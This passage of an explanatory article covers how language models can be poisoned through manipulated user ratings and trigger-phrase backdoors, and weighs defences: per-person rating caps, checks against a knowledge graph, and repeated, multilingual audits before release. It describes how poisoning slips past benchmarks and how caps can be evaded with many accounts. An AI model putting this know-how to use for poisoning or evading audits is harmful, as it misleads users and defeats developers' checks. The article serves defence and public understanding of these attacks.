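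The attack changed which statement the model preferred much more than what it said when writing freely, which is how most people use a chatbot. At ordinary volumes, the model went back to its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its free answers contained the false claim.

The number of poisoned ratings again seemed to matter more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

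Nobody outside the companies knows whether this would work on a commercial chatbot. Developers may discard ratings from suspicious accounts, compare ratings with other evidence or give them very little weight, but they publish few details. In its account of its sycophantic update, OpenAI confirmed that ratings have influenced ChatGPT, but did not show that one person's ratings could. Hillel and colleagues tested the attack only on openly available models, and they informed major developers of the weakness.

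One defence is to limit how much each person can contribute. The experiments suggest that the limit should be a fixed number, not a percentage. With a limit of 0.1% of the ratings, one person could add two ratings to a set of 2,000 but 1,000 to a set of a million, which is five times as many as the attacker used in the main experiment. None of these studies tested such a limit. One person could get around it by opening many accounts, as is also possible with OpenStreetMap's edit limit for newcomers.

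A limit on how much each person can contribute does more harm where a few honest people make most of the contributions, as on OpenStreetMap, where a strict cap would mostly remove good ones. A cap would do less harm to a chatbot's feedback, because a chatbot has many users and none of them needs to rate thousands of answers.

### Checking answers against a separate record

Another defence works regardless of how the false claim got in. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If an answer contains a relationship that the database doesn't support, the software flags it. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of its flags were justified. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, says the check runs almost in real time on ordinary computers.

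As with vandalism detectors, a much smaller share of flags would be correct where harmful answers are rare. If half the test passages were harmful, the figures imply that in a set of 1,000 answers, ten of them harmful, the software would catch nine and wrongly flag about 209. A hospital might accept that many false alarms when checking drug doses, but users of a general chatbot would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

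The check also needs a record that is reliable, current and separate from the data that somebody may have poisoned. Medicine has such databases because experts maintain them. For street names, a developer could use the council's official register, but if the register still listed Station Road, the check would flag the correct answer as wrong. Checking against OpenStreetMap would catch nothing if the model had looked the street up there. The most obscure facts are the hardest to check this way, even though they are the easiest to falsify. For example, no database records the winners of every card-game championship.

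### Audits before release

Developers can also test a model for poisoning before releasing it, but general tests are poorly suited to finding it. The poisoned medical models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as the clean ones. Souly and colleagues' method was meant to leave a model behaving normally unless the chosen phrase appeared in its input, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to try it. A benchmark of a few thousand questions has almost no chance of including one altered street name.

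Audits are more likely to catch false claims if they concentrate on subjects that somebody has a reason to falsify and ask each question more than once. When Mistral was asked the same question about Volnoye eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating it as settled fact. If a model repeats a false claim in a quarter of its answers, asking once will miss the problem 75% of the time, while asking eight times will miss it only about 10% of the time ($0.75^8$).

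The language of the questions also matters. An auditor who had asked about Latvia's election only in English would have found hostile-state sources in about 10% of answers, while Russian speakers were getting them in 35%. Even a thorough audit before release covers only what the model has learned and what its search tool can find that week. Germain's ranking took less than a day to reach three Google and OpenAI products that were already in use, so systems that search the web need further audits for as long as people rely on them.
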